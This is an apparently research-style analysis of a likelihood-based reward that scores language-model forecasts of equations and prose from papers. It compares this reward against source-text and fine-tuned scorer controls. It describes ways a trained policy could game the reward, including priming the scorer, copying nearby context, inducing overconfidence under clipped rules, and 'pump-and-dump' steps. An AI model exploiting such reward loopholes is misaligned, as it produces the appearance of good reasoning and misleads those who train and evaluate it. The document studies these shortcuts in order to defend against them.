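The ladder's step from an empty scaffold to source text has a design problem. The empty slot, the forecast and the true target all sit inside the scaffold, but both context controls drop it. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark that includes a test of retrieving relevant messages from long conversations, states the usual principle that each control should destroy one property and hold the others fixed, so that a drop in the score has one possible cause. Ranard's context control changes both the content and the format of the prompt, as does the vague sentence in the toy case.

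In a pilot, he instead put the same source text into the message slot, inside the scaffold, but this did no better than leaving the slot empty. He gives no figures for the pilot. The pilot and the main control together cover three of the four possible combinations.

| | No added source text | Same-budget source text |
|---|---|---|
| With the scaffold | 0 (the baseline) | No improvement, in the pilot |
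| Without the scaffold | Not reported | 0.096 |

The missing condition is the equation's opening on its own. If it scored 0.096 above the empty scaffold, the nearby source text would have contributed nothing, and the control would only have measured how much a scaffold with nothing useful in it lowers the score. If it scored around zero, the whole 0.096 would come from the source text, which would then raise the score outside the scaffold but not inside it. The comparison between same-budget and triple-budget context changes only the amount of text, so it avoids this problem and shows that additional source text raises the score.

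Ranard used the stronger version of the context control, and GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat it by a wide margin. It is less clear what that margin measures and how far the result carries over to training. A policy cannot remove the scaffold, so the pilot is closer to what a copying policy would face, and there copying earned nothing. But the pilot's messages were crude and put running text, often ordinary prose, into the middle of an equation. A trained policy might learn to copy only fragments that fit there, or to close the first equation early and continue with source text as if the scaffold had ended. Ranard's untrained controls do not test either possibility, although he also built a harsher control by fine-tuning the scorer on context alone.

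### What a second scorer adds

Ranard repeated the main comparison with Kimi K2.6 to check whether messages did well because of some peculiarity of Qwen3-8B. The gains were somewhat smaller, but GPT-5.5 with any amount of reasoning stayed ahead of Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.4 nano came last. The main result therefore probably does not depend on one model's quirks.

The second scorer is much less useful against shortcuts that work on language models in general. In the toy equations, Kimi K2.6 ranked all five conditions in the same order as Qwen3-8B, with the vague sentence again above the empty scaffold. Priming therefore affected both scorers, so agreement between them cannot rule it out. Because both models predict text token by token, they could also share other weaknesses.

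The agreement is also weak evidence about adversarial strings, because none of the predictors optimised its messages against either scorer. Searching for messages that raise one model's score and then checking them on the other would be a more demanding test. Ranard ran the ladder only with Qwen3-8B, so there are no published results for Kimi K2.6 with triple-budget context or the true target.

### Longer passages of prose

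Ranard also tested longer continuations, which mix prose and mathematics, at 661 cuts from 40 papers. The predictor again saw 10,000 characters and wrote about 1,800, of which the scorer received the first 1,000. This time the scaffold contained the last 2,000 characters before the cut, then the message under a comment labeling it as notes about what comes next, then the same 2,000 characters again. The control was 3,000 continuous characters of source text with no scaffold.

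The table gives the forecast's gain over that control when Ranard scored only the first 50, 100, 200 or 400 tokens of the true continuation.

| Predictor | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.035 ± 0.004 | 0.028 ± 0.003 | 0.019 ± 0.003 | 0.011 ± 0.002 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.033 ± 0.003 | 0.025 ± 0.003 | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
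| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low reasoning | 0.003 ± 0.003 | 0.003 ± 0.002 | 0.000 ± 0.002 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |

Even over the first 50 tokens, GPT-5.5's average gain per token is about a sixth of its gain on equations. Multiplying each average by the number of tokens gives totals of roughly 1.8 nats over the first 50 tokens and 4.4 over 400, so about 40 percent of the gain comes in the first eighth of the passage. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts with low reasoning helped no more than the extra 1,000 characters of older source text that the control received. Reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5.

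Ranard attributes the weaker results to the length of the targets and the many ways an author could have phrased them. The scorer's context may be another reason. In the prose experiment, the scorer receives 2,000 characters of the paper with or without a message. In the equation experiment, it receives only the equation's opening, so a message can also earn reward by giving facts about notation and subject that a few lines of the paper would have supplied.

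### Another item's message

A different kind of substitute would address priming more directly. Instead of replacing the forecast with source text, the experimenter gives the scorer a forecast that the same predictor wrote for some other equation. Everything generic about the message stays the same, including the scaffold, the predictor's style and the typeset mathematics. Only the connection with this particular target disappears. Writing s for the clipped score, i for the equation and j for the other one, the item-specific part of the gain is the average of

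s(Xᵢ, Zᵢ, Yᵢ) − s(Xᵢ, Zⱼ, Yᵢ)

If the other equation comes from an unrelated paper, its forecast should carry no information about this target, so any gain it produces over the empty slot is priming.

Ranard's paper reports no control that replaces the message with context or an empty template, for either equations or prose. Running one on his benchmark would only require repeating the scoring, because the forecasts already exist.

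Researchers have used the same idea in related tests. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs written rationales with random claims and finds that the performance of a classifier meant to check their consistency falls to near the chance level of 12.5 percent. This suggests that the classifier had been using the rationales' content rather than their style. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) studies a system that accepts a model's answer if enough answers recovered by a separate check match it. In one setting, randomly re-pairing the answers with the evidence cut the share of problems with accepted answers from 75.7 percent to about 1 percent.

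A likelihood score has no chance level, so it is harder to interpret when another item's forecast replaces the right one. Ranard's scaffold states that both equations are the same, so a wrong ending could mislead the scorer and produce a lower score than an empty slot would. Subtracting that low score would then exaggerate how much the right forecast had contributed. It would be safer to report the scores with the item's own forecast, with another item's forecast and with an empty slot.

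If the substituted forecast comes from another paper, it differs in topic and notation as well as in the equation itself. A forecast from the same paper keeps the author's notation, so the comparison would come closer to isolating the prediction of this specific equation. It would have to be a forecast for an earlier equation, though, because the predictor for a later one may have seen the target in its 10,000 characters of context.

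The swap also cannot detect context stuffing, because text copied from the right paper is specific to the item and would beat text copied from another paper. The two kinds of control detect different shortcuts, so a reward designer would want both.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* uses a version of this comparison, the random-chapter subtraction, to address a problem that appeared in training. With the plain likelihood reward, the policy became repetitive and drifted toward generic advice, such as that the chapter is interesting. With the subtraction, the ratio of distinct words to total words in the final plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. Greater variety does not prove that the plans predict better, but the training problem suggests that generic messages are a practical concern for rewards of this type.

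The proposed control compares different messages on the same target, whereas the reward compares the same plan on different targets. The control is better for auditing because some chapters are easier to improve than others, which can skew a comparison between targets.

### Precedents in language inference, explanations and peer review

Testing with part of the input missing goes back at least to research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labeled a significant portion of two standard test sets because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns that gave away the answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language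 Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets and argued that every future dataset should report such a baseline. Researchers are still correcting for these patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not" and "nobody" among the words that a hypothesis-only model associates with contradiction. The counterpart in Ranard's benchmark would be the equation's opening without scaffold or context, which his results don't include.

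Tests that judge a model's explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's output have a related problem, because an explanation can help simply by stating the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) separates explanations by whether an observer model can predict the output from the explanation alone, measures how much the explanations help in each group, and averages the two groups with equal weight. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) argues that frequent leakage may still overwhelm this average. The method does not transfer directly to tests with a hidden target, where a message that gives away the answer is a success. But one could group Ranard's equations by how much of the target already appears in the nearby text and report the forecast's advantage for each group.

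The closest precedent is GEM, a score for peer reviews from *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024). It measures how much one review of a paper raises the log-probability of another review of it. Because two reviews can resemble each other superficially, a language model first rewrites both in a standard style. A stricter version, GEM-S, also gives the scorer a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, both with and without the candidate review, so that repeating the abstract adds little to the score.

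The filters raised the score's rank correlation with an instructor's grades on about 180 student reviews, from 0.300 without either filter to 0.431 with rewriting and 0.479 with both. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues also replaced human reviews of conference papers with reviews that a model had written from the abstract alone. This lowered the score by 0.19 standard deviations with rewriting only and by 0.57 with the abstract as shared context. Adding fixed, meaningless sentences to the reviews did not significantly raise the score in either version.

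Changing the shared context also changed who scored highest. Several large models outscored human reviewers when the scorer had only the abstract, but human reviewers scored highest when it also had a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated. The likely explanation, which Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that the models had been rewarded for repeating points from the paper that human reviewers left out.

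Ranard's equation experiment has no comparison of this kind. It compares a message without context to context without a message, so it shows that the forecast helps the scorer more than a few hundred characters of the paper do, but not that it would help a scorer that had read what the predictor read. Two data points allow only a crude guess about that. Tripling the source text added 0.068 to the control's score, and if each further tripling added the same, the control would match GPT-5.5's forecast at about 27 times the original budget. For most targets that is between 2,400 and 12,000 characters, roughly the amount of text the predictor had. More distant text is probably less useful, so the forecast may well still score higher. A direct test would give the scorer all 10,000 characters and measure how much adding the message raises the score.

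## How the scoring rule changes which shortcuts pay

All the comparisons with source text so far use the clipped score. Under plain log-probability, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts would have scored below the context control instead of above it. The clipped score's floor accounts for this difference, but it also lets a message earn reward by making the scorer overconfident.

### Catastrophic tokens

In the toy equations, one token can account for nearly all of a forecast's loss. Suppose the target is X + A + B and the forecast was X + B + A. After "X +", the scorer predicts B, because the target has matched the forecast so far. The true token, A, then adds about 3.5 nats of loss, out of 3.6 for the whole target (if each symbol is one token). The scorer recovers immediately and gives the final B a probability of 0.993. Setting a floor of −2 on each token's log-probability cuts the loss on A to 2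 nats and raises the average log-probability per token from −0.713 to −0.407.

Removing the floor hurts the forecast with a wrong symbol, X + Y, more. Without a floor, it gains only 0.07 nats per token over the empty scaffold, while the vague sentence about sums, scored without the scaffold, gains 1.36. With the floor, the gains are 0.64 and 0.44, respectively. The partly correct forecast therefore outscores the priming sentence only when there is a floor, and the same is true for the target X + B + A.

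On the full equation benchmark, Ranard recalculated the gain over same-budget source text under six scoring rules. Two of them compress large losses smoothly instead of cutting them off, one by taking the square root of each token's loss and the other by taking the logarithm of one plus the loss.

| Rule | GPT-5.5, high: Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.5, high: Kimi K2.6 | Nano, high: Qwen3-8B | Nano, high: Kimi K2.6 | Nano, low: Qwen3-8B | Nano, low: Kimi K2.6 |
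|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability | 0.134 | 0.129 | −0.048 | −0.020 | −0.089 | −0.058 |
| Floor at −5 | 0.236 | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.018 | 0.040 | −0.017 |
| Floor at −3 | 0.227 | 0.179 | 0.106 | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.030 |
| Floor at −2 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.049 |
| Square root | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.038 |
| Log of one plus loss | 0.129 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

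The drop from a clipped to a plain figure is the extra loss below the floor that the forecast causes, compared with the control. This is 0.156 nats per token for nano with high reasoning and Qwen3-8B as the scorer, and 0.067 for GPT-5.5. On a 100-token target, the nano difference would total about 16 nats, which two or three very badly predicted tokens could produce.

All nine predictor settings rank in the same order under every scoring rule and with both scorers, even with no floor, so the choice of rule does not explain why GPT-5.5 ranks above GPT-5.4 nano. The rule does affect whether nano beats the control, which is copied source text. Under plain log-probability, all three nano settings score below the control. With a floor at −5, all three score above it when Qwen3-8B is the scorer, but the low-reasoning setting falls slightly below it when Kimi K2.6 is the scorer.

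The negative figures are accurate. By ordinary log-loss, the scorer predicts the papers worse after reading nano's forecasts than after reading nearby source text. But the toy equations show that a low plain score does not mean the forecast contained little information.

### What the floor costs

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The clipped score isn't proper, but plain log-probability is, which is why the divergence terms in the decomposition of lift can't be negative.

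Suppose only two tokens are possible and the more likely one has a true probability of 0.8. The table compares a scorer that assigns that token 0.8 with one that a message has led to assign it 0.99. These calculations and the break-even point below follow directly from the formulas and are not from the cited papers.

| Rule | Expected score at 0.8 | Expected score at 0.99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
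| Plain log-probability | −0.500 | −0.929 | −0.429 |
| Floor at −5 | −0.500 | −0.929 | −0.429 |
| Floor at −3 | −0.500 | −0.608 | −0.108 |
| Floor at −2 | −0.500 | −0.408 | +0.092 |
| Square root | −0.632 | −0.509 | +0.122 |
| Log of one plus loss | −0.353 | −0.353 | 0.000 |
| Average token probability | 0.680 | 0.794 | +0.114 |

With Ranard's floor, the message earns 0.092 nats even though it carries no information about the next token and makes the scorer's probabilities less accurate. Those probabilities were already accurate without the message, so under plain log-probability no uninformative message could have gained anything on average. The logarithm of one plus the loss is not proper either, because a scorer pushed to a probability of 0.95 would average −0.317, better than the accurate scorer's −0.353.

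To find out when overconfidence pays, let q be the true probability of the likelier token and r the probability the scorer assigns to it. Once r exceeds 1 − e⁻², or about 0.865, the other token is below the floor and costs 2 nats however improbable the scorer makes it. The expected score is then

q ln r − 2(1 − q)

which keeps rising with r and approaches −2(1 − q) at complete confidence. An accurate scorer's expected score, for q up to 0.865, is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Complete confidence does better when

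−2(1 − q) > q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

When the likelier token has true probability q, a calibrated prediction and a confident one have equal expected scores at q ≈ 0.69. Between about 0.69 and 1, the overconfident prediction has the higher expected score. Above 0.865, both predictions lose 2 nats whenever the unlikely token appears, and the confident one scores higher whenever the likelier token appears.

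The two-token case is the most favourable one for an accurate scorer. If the remaining probability is spread over more tokens, the accurate scorer's expected score falls, while the confident scorer's stays at −2(1 − q). If every alternative is below the floor, the confident scorer has the higher expected score even when the most likely token has a probability of only 0.3.

A lower floor reduces the gain from overconfidence. In the two-token case, complete overconfidence adds at most 0.126 nats with the floor at −2, 0.049 at −3 and 0.007 at −5. The break-even point rises to about 0.87 at −3 and 0.98 at −5. But a lower floor also lets a single very unlikely token reduce the score by more.

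These figures are possible gains, not measured ones. To achieve them, a message would have to increase the scorer's confidence mainly in tokens that it already rightly favours, and Ranard did not search for such messages. GPT-5.4 nano's results do fit overconfidence, with a gain when the floor is applied and a loss without it. Catastrophic tokens produce the same pattern, so the averages are consistent with both explanations. The swap proposed earlier, scoring each equation with another equation's forecast, would help distinguish them. If the wrong forecast also gained with the floor and lost without it, generic overconfidence would be the more likely explanation.

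A designer could also limit the damage from a bad token while keeping a proper rule. Instead of flooring the score, the designer would mix the scorer's probabilities with the message and without it, weighted for instance at 86.5 and 13.5 percent, and take the plain logarithm of the result. No token could score more than 2 nats below the no-message baseline. The earlier limit on uninformative messages would still hold because the mixture is also a set of probabilities. In the two-token example, the message that pushes the scorer to 0.99 would lose about 0.20 nats. In the earlier coin example, the hint that is right nine times in ten would gain 0.36 nats instead of 0.001. The cited papers do not test this rule.

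Training results suggest that improper rules affect confidence. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on competition mathematics with several rewards. The model's perplexity on the reference answers was 2.2 with the log-probability reward and 7.1 with the plain probability reward, although accuracy was almost the same when the model always chose its most likely token (43.3 and 44.2 percent). They explain that the probability reward is nearly the same whether the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 or zero, whereas the log-probability reward differs greatly. The model being trained also supplied the probabilities used to score it, so training changed those probabilities directly as well as the messages.

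### How other rules treat easy and hard tokens

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the common rewards as different ways of combining the same token probabilities. It adds the geometric mean and two weighted sums, one weighting each token by 1/p and the other by −log p, where p is the token's probability after an empty message. Both sums give more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly without reasoning.

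Suppose a 20-token answer has 19 easy tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and one hard token with a probability of 0.05. A useful message raises the hard token to 0.50 but has the side effect of lowering the easy tokens to 0.92. A priming message raises the easy tokens to 0.98 and leaves the hard one unchanged. The table gives each message's gain over an empty message under each scoring rule. The rules use different scales, so gains can be compared only within a row.

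| Rule | Useful message | Priming message |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per token | +0.085 | +0.030 |
| Clipped score, floor at −2 | +0.035 | +0.030 |
| Probability of the whole answer | +0.084 | +0.015 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | +0.072 | +0.025 |
| Average token probability | −0.006 | +0.029 |
| Sum weighted by 1/p | +8.40 | +0.60 |
| Sum weighted by −log p | +1.32 | +0.03 |

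Under the average, the useful message scores worse than writing nothing, because small losses on many easy tokens outweigh a large gain on the one token that needed reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues say this is why an average can reward trivial or empty reasoning, and they use it to explain the collapse they observed when training with that reward. Under the clipped score, the useful message does only slightly better than writing nothing, because raising the hard token's probability from 0.05 to the floor of 0.135 adds nothing to the score.

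The average also affects which answer tokens a self-scoring policy learns. In the supervised part of the gradient, each token's weight is proportional to its probability, so an easy token at 0.95 gets 19 times the weight of the hard token at 0.05. A log-probability reward weights all tokens equally. This weighting doesn't arise with a frozen scorer under either reward.

For a single fixed target, the geometric mean, the whole-answer probability and the log-probability always rank messages in the same order, because they rise and fall together. The size of the differences between messages' scores depends on which one is used. On long targets, the whole-answer probability exaggerates these differences and becomes too small to be useful. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with long proofs, training Llama on the whole-answer probability left its perplexity unchanged at 3.62, while training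 on the log-probability lowered it to 3.04.

Rescaling the rewards within each group of sampled messages would make them large enough to use, but a message that improved the total log-probability by 10 nats would still have about 22,000 times the reward of the others. That is only 0.024 nats per token on a target of 416 tokens, the average length of the reference answers in Wang, Liu and colleagues' training data. Almost all the credit would go to the best message in each group, even if its advantage was slight and stylistic.

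The geometric mean avoids this problem because it adjusts for message length. Wang, Liu and colleagues also argue that it is robust because a single token with near-zero probability brings the whole reward close to zero. That is true for short answers but much less so for theirs. In a 416-token answer, making one token a thousand times less likely lowers the geometric mean by less than 2 percent. This may be why training with the geometric mean, like training with the average, barely raised the probability of the hardest tokens compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Weighting by 1/p raised it by up to 15 percent.

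Difficulty weights also have a weakness, because a token can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to reasoning. The 1/p rule gives the same reward for raising a token from 0.001 to 0.01 as for raising one from 0.05 to 0.50, although the first token remains very unlikely. The −log p rule gives the first change about a twentieth of the reward for the second. In a task like Ranard's, either weighting could make context stuffing more attractive, since an author's unusual symbols are hard to guess without the paper and easy to copy from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues' setting mostly avoids this, because the policy scores its own messages and already has the whole question.

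The case against the average is inconclusive. Yu and colleagues tested it mainly on short answers and found that it tracked answer quality better than the normalized product of probabilities (the geometric mean). In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof experiments, the average reached a perplexity of 3.05, against 3.04 for log-probability. But the messages shrank to a few tokens under both rewards, so these results give little evidence of how either rule treats substantial reasoning.

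### Rewarding each step: pump-and-dump

The rules so far score a message once, when it is complete. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measure the answer's average log-probability after every reasoning step. Let ℓ₀ be the value before any reasoning and ℓₖ the value after step k. The obvious reward for step k is the increase, ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁, but this allows a trick they call "pump-and-dump", in which the policy writes something that makes the answer less likely, then restores the old probability and is rewarded for the recovery.

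A detour that lowers the value and then restores it adds to the total reward if the reward counts increases and ignores decreases. If the reward also subtracted decreases, the total would always be the final value minus the starting value ℓ₀, so the detour would add nothing. Individual steps could still get credit for only reversing an earlier decrease, though.

The repair is to reward a step only for exceeding the best value so far. Let

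h₀ = ℓ₀, hₖ = max(hₖ₋₁, ℓₖ), gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁)

Here hₖ is the running maximum and gₖ is the reward for step k. In this example, the policy makes the answer less likely, restores its likelihood, and then makes real progress.

| Step | Log-probability ℓₖ | Reward for any increase | Running maximum hₖ | Reward for a new maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.0 | n/a | −2.0 | n/a |
| 1 | −3.5 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
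| 2 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | n/a | 2.5 | n/a | 1.0 |

The proof that this always works is short. By induction, hₖ is the largest of ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ: this is true at the start, and each step takes the larger of the old maximum and the new value. Subtracting hₖ₋₁ from both sides of the definition of hₖ gives

hₖ − hₖ₋₁ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁) = gₖ

So each reward is the amount by which the running maximum rises. When we add the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel:

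g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K = (h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h_K − h_{K−1}) = h_K − h₀ = max(ℓ₀, …, ℓ_K) − ℓ₀

A detour adds nothing to this total if its values never exceed the earlier maximum and the later values stay the same. The total can't exceed −ℓ₀, because a log-probability is never above zero.

However, the total depends on the highest value reached during the reasoning rather than the final value. A policy that reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one keeps the full process reward, which is one reason Wang, Wang and colleagues add a separate reward for a correct final answer. They also acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the answer more likely, and that longer reasoning has more chances to reach a high value by luck. If each step's value were ℓ₀ plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected reward would be 0.40 standard deviations for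 one step and 1.54 for ten. Dividing the reward by the number of steps would reduce this advantage but would also penalize harmless detours.

The repair does nothing to prevent priming. An opening step that only indicates what kind of answer will follow can raise the score to a new maximum, and the policy keeps that reward whatever it writes next.

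## A control trained to exploit context: fine-tuning the scorer

The untrained controls show how much reward crude copying gets, but training would push a policy toward strategies that score higher. For his strictest control, Ranard therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict equation endings from the source text, without a forecast, and tested it on papers outside its training set. GPT-5.5's forecasts, scored with the original Qwen3-8B, still beat this control, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not.

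### Priming through the weights

A message can change the scorer's predictions only through its input, while fine-tuning changes them through the weights. Ranard argues that fine-tuning is generally more flexible, because gradient search can find adjustments that nobody would write by hand. The control should therefore capture most of what a generic message could gain by copying or rearranging nearby text, or by steering the scorer toward the task with wording and layout.

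Context distillation makes the idea plausible. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes it as using a model with a prompt to train a copy without the prompt to behave as if it had it. If a fixed priming sentence raised the scores on Ranard's benchmark, distillation could move much of its effect into the weights. Ranard trained the weights directly to raise the score, without using a priming sentence.

Such training can pick up facts about the benchmark that are not specific to any one equation. For example, every target is at least 50 characters long, so no equation ends just after the cut. The original scorer has no access to this information, but a fine-tuned scorer can learn it, and a message could also convey it.

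Ranard trained the scorer with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. The inner dimension shared by B and A is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The training objective was based on the clipped score. A floor causes a problem for training, because a token below it contributes a constant and therefore no gradient. In a related experiment on prose, Ranard added a small penalty on the plain log-probability so that these tokens would still have some influence:

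loss = −(1/T) Σₜ max(log pₜ, −2) − λ (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the true token and λ is a small weight.

The training and test data come from different papers. Equations from one paper share notation and sometimes whole expressions, which the adapter could have memorised if the data had been split by equation. The paper doesn't state the adapter's rank, the number of training papers or how many characters of source text the fine-tuned scorer received, all of which affect how strict the control is.

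### Results on equations

On 220 equations from 25 held-out papers, the trained control scored 0.200 above the empty scaffold (standard error 0.017), and GPT-5.5's high-reasoning forecasts scored 0.082 above the control (standard error 0.013). The forecasts therefore scored 0.282 above the empty scaffold, and the control achieved 71 percent of that gain without any forecast. On the larger set of 731 equations, untrained source text of about the message's length achieved only 32 percent of the forecasts' gain.

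The comparison favours the control in one respect, because Ranard fine-tuned its scorer on the task but not the scorer that received the forecasts. However, Ranard trained this control only for Qwen3-8B, so there is no check with a second scorer.

Ranard reports that GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts do not beat the control, but he gives no figure. The full benchmark allows a rough estimate if the gaps between predictors there also hold on the 220 equations. The figures in the last column are 0.082 minus each predictor's gap to GPT-5.5 with high reasoning.

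| Predictor | Advantage over same-budget context, full benchmark | Advantage over the trained control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.201 | 0.082 (measured) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium reasoning | 0.184 | 0.065 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.166 | 0.047 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning | 0.108 | −0.011 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low reasoning | 0.080 | −0.039 (estimated) |

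On this estimate, nano with high reasoning roughly ties with the control, and nano with low reasoning loses to it. GPT-5.5 would probably beat the control even without reasoning.

### Tuning both sides on prose

For the longer prose passages, Ranard fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on papers separate from the test papers. One learned to predict the target from the full scaffold, with forecasts by GPT-5.4 nano in the message slot, and the other from 3,000 characters of source text. This comparison is more even than the one on equations because each scorer was trained on the kind of prompt it would receive.

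The copy that received forecasts did better on the clipped score, most clearly over the first tokens of the target, but not on plain log-probability. Ranard points out that he had trained neither copy to do well on the catastrophic tokens that dominate the plain score. He gives no figures and calls the comparison exploratory, so it adds little to the equation result.

A reward designer could still use this design in training by tuning a scorer on the scaffold and freezing it before any policy trains against it. Generic priming should then gain less, because the weights would already provide much of its effect. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that after a model has absorbed a context into its weights, supplying the same context again can lower its performance. A sentence that primes the original scorer might therefore do nothing for the tuned one, or harm it. The designer would also have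 to audit the tuned scorer separately, because an audit of the original would reveal little about which strings work on it.

### Can fine-tuning match any message?

Beating the control shows that forecasts beat every shortcut message only if the control scores at least as high as the best shortcut message a policy could write. Ranard's claim that weights are more flexible than strings is a reason to expect the control to score that high, though he did not measure it.

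For a message that stays the same across all equations, theory mostly supports him. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence about which task a pretrained model is facing. In the ideal case, a long enough prompt can make the model's predictions optimal if the target is a single task that its pretraining covered. If the target is a mixture of several tasks or requires substantially new behaviour, a prompt may fail, and then only changing the weights may work.

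Their experiments used networks pretrained on sequences of coin flips, with a different random bias for each sequence. After h heads in n flips, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Putting flips in front of a sequence can prepare the predictor for a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, but the closest six flips can bring its prediction is 0.25, with one head and five tails. A soft prompt, made of six learned vectors instead of tokens, reached optimal performance on this coin. Soft prompts could not optimally adapt the networks to a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, but fine-tuning the weights could.

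*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) goes further and constructs a transformer and a two-example dataset that the transformer can reproduce exactly if its weights are tuned, but not with a prompt of any length. This is a worst case, and the gap between prompting and tuning weights may be small in practice. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that soft prompts matched full fine-tuning once models had billions of parameters. But a policy can write only ordinary tokens, and in the coin experiments the best token prompt did worse than a soft prompt of the same length.

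The case is weaker when the message can change with every equation. The adapter has far more adjustable numbers than a message has tokens, but the same adapter is used for all 220 equations, while a policy writes a different message for each. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, the adapter has to suit a mixture of papers, while each message only has to indicate one. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022) introduces three methods for using a model without changing its weights, including input-dependent prompts, and reports that some of them outperformed fine-tuning.

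Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive a formula that shows what one adapter would have to reproduce. Let a be the output of an attention layer at some token without the message, a′ its output with the message, and W the first weight matrix after that layer. The following change to W has exactly the same effect as the message:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², we get ΔW·a = W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The change has rank one, so a very small adapter could represent it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and to more realistic transformer blocks, where some biases change too.

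At first sight this seems to settle the matter in Ranard's favour, because every message is equivalent to a small change of weights. But a and a′ differ from token to token and from equation to equation, so ΔW does too. A single fixed change M that reproduced a message's effect at n tokens would have to satisfy

M aᵢ = W(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

The outputs of a rank-r matrix all lie in an r-dimensional space, so a small adapter generally can't reproduce many unrelated corrections exactly. The control only needs to score as well as the message, by any means, so it doesn't need exact corrections, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will reach that score.

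### Three ways the control could be too weak

The control may be undertrained. If all its training papers came from the benchmark, they supplied at most 1,143 of the benchmark's equations. That may be enough, because Qwen3-8B could presumably already produce typeset mathematics and only had to learn this task's requirements. But Ranard shows no learning curve. If the score was still rising when training stopped, the control's gain of 0.200 is a lower bound on what context alone can achieve. That gain would have to rise by 0.082, or 41 percent, to match GPT-5.5's.

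This is harder to judge because the length of the context is unstated. If the trained control received the same-budget text, fine-tuning roughly doubled the 0.096 gain from this text without training. If it received three times as much text, fine-tuning added only about 0.04, which would suggest that the training did little. Both estimates are approximate because the 220 equations are a subset of those in the ladder.

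A second weakness is that this control, like the untrained ones, may lack the distant passages that a policy could copy. The adapter can't supply them, because the data are split by paper and it was never trained on the test papers. One remedy is to fine-tune the scorer on all 10,000 characters that the predictor sees. That control would have more text than any message could carry, so a forecast that beat it would be much stronger evidence against context stuffing.

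Finally, a message can prime the scorer for one paper. A policy might write that the author puts a spacing mark before each comma and numbers only the last line of an equation. The trained control can infer some of these habits, but only from the text in its own context and only as well as an 8-billion-parameter model can. GPT-5.5 is presumably a stronger model and has more text to work from. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that context distillation needs a separate round of optimisation for each new context, so one adapter shared by all papers is not the weight-based equivalent of a message written for each. Such priming does carry information about the target, but a designer who wants to reward reasoning alone can't rely on the trained control to rule it out.

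### What the clipped objective may have taught the scorer

Because Ranard trained for the clipped score, the control may have learned to exploit the floor as well as the context. In the earlier two-token case, the likelier token has true probability q and the scorer assigns it r. Plain log-probability then gives an average gradient of q − r on that token's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability), which is zero when the scorer is accurate.

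Once r is high enough to put the other token below the floor, the gradient becomes q(1 − r), which is positive until the scorer is completely confident. If the loss includes the penalty on plain log-probability, with weight λ, training settles at

r = q(1 + λ)/(q + λ)

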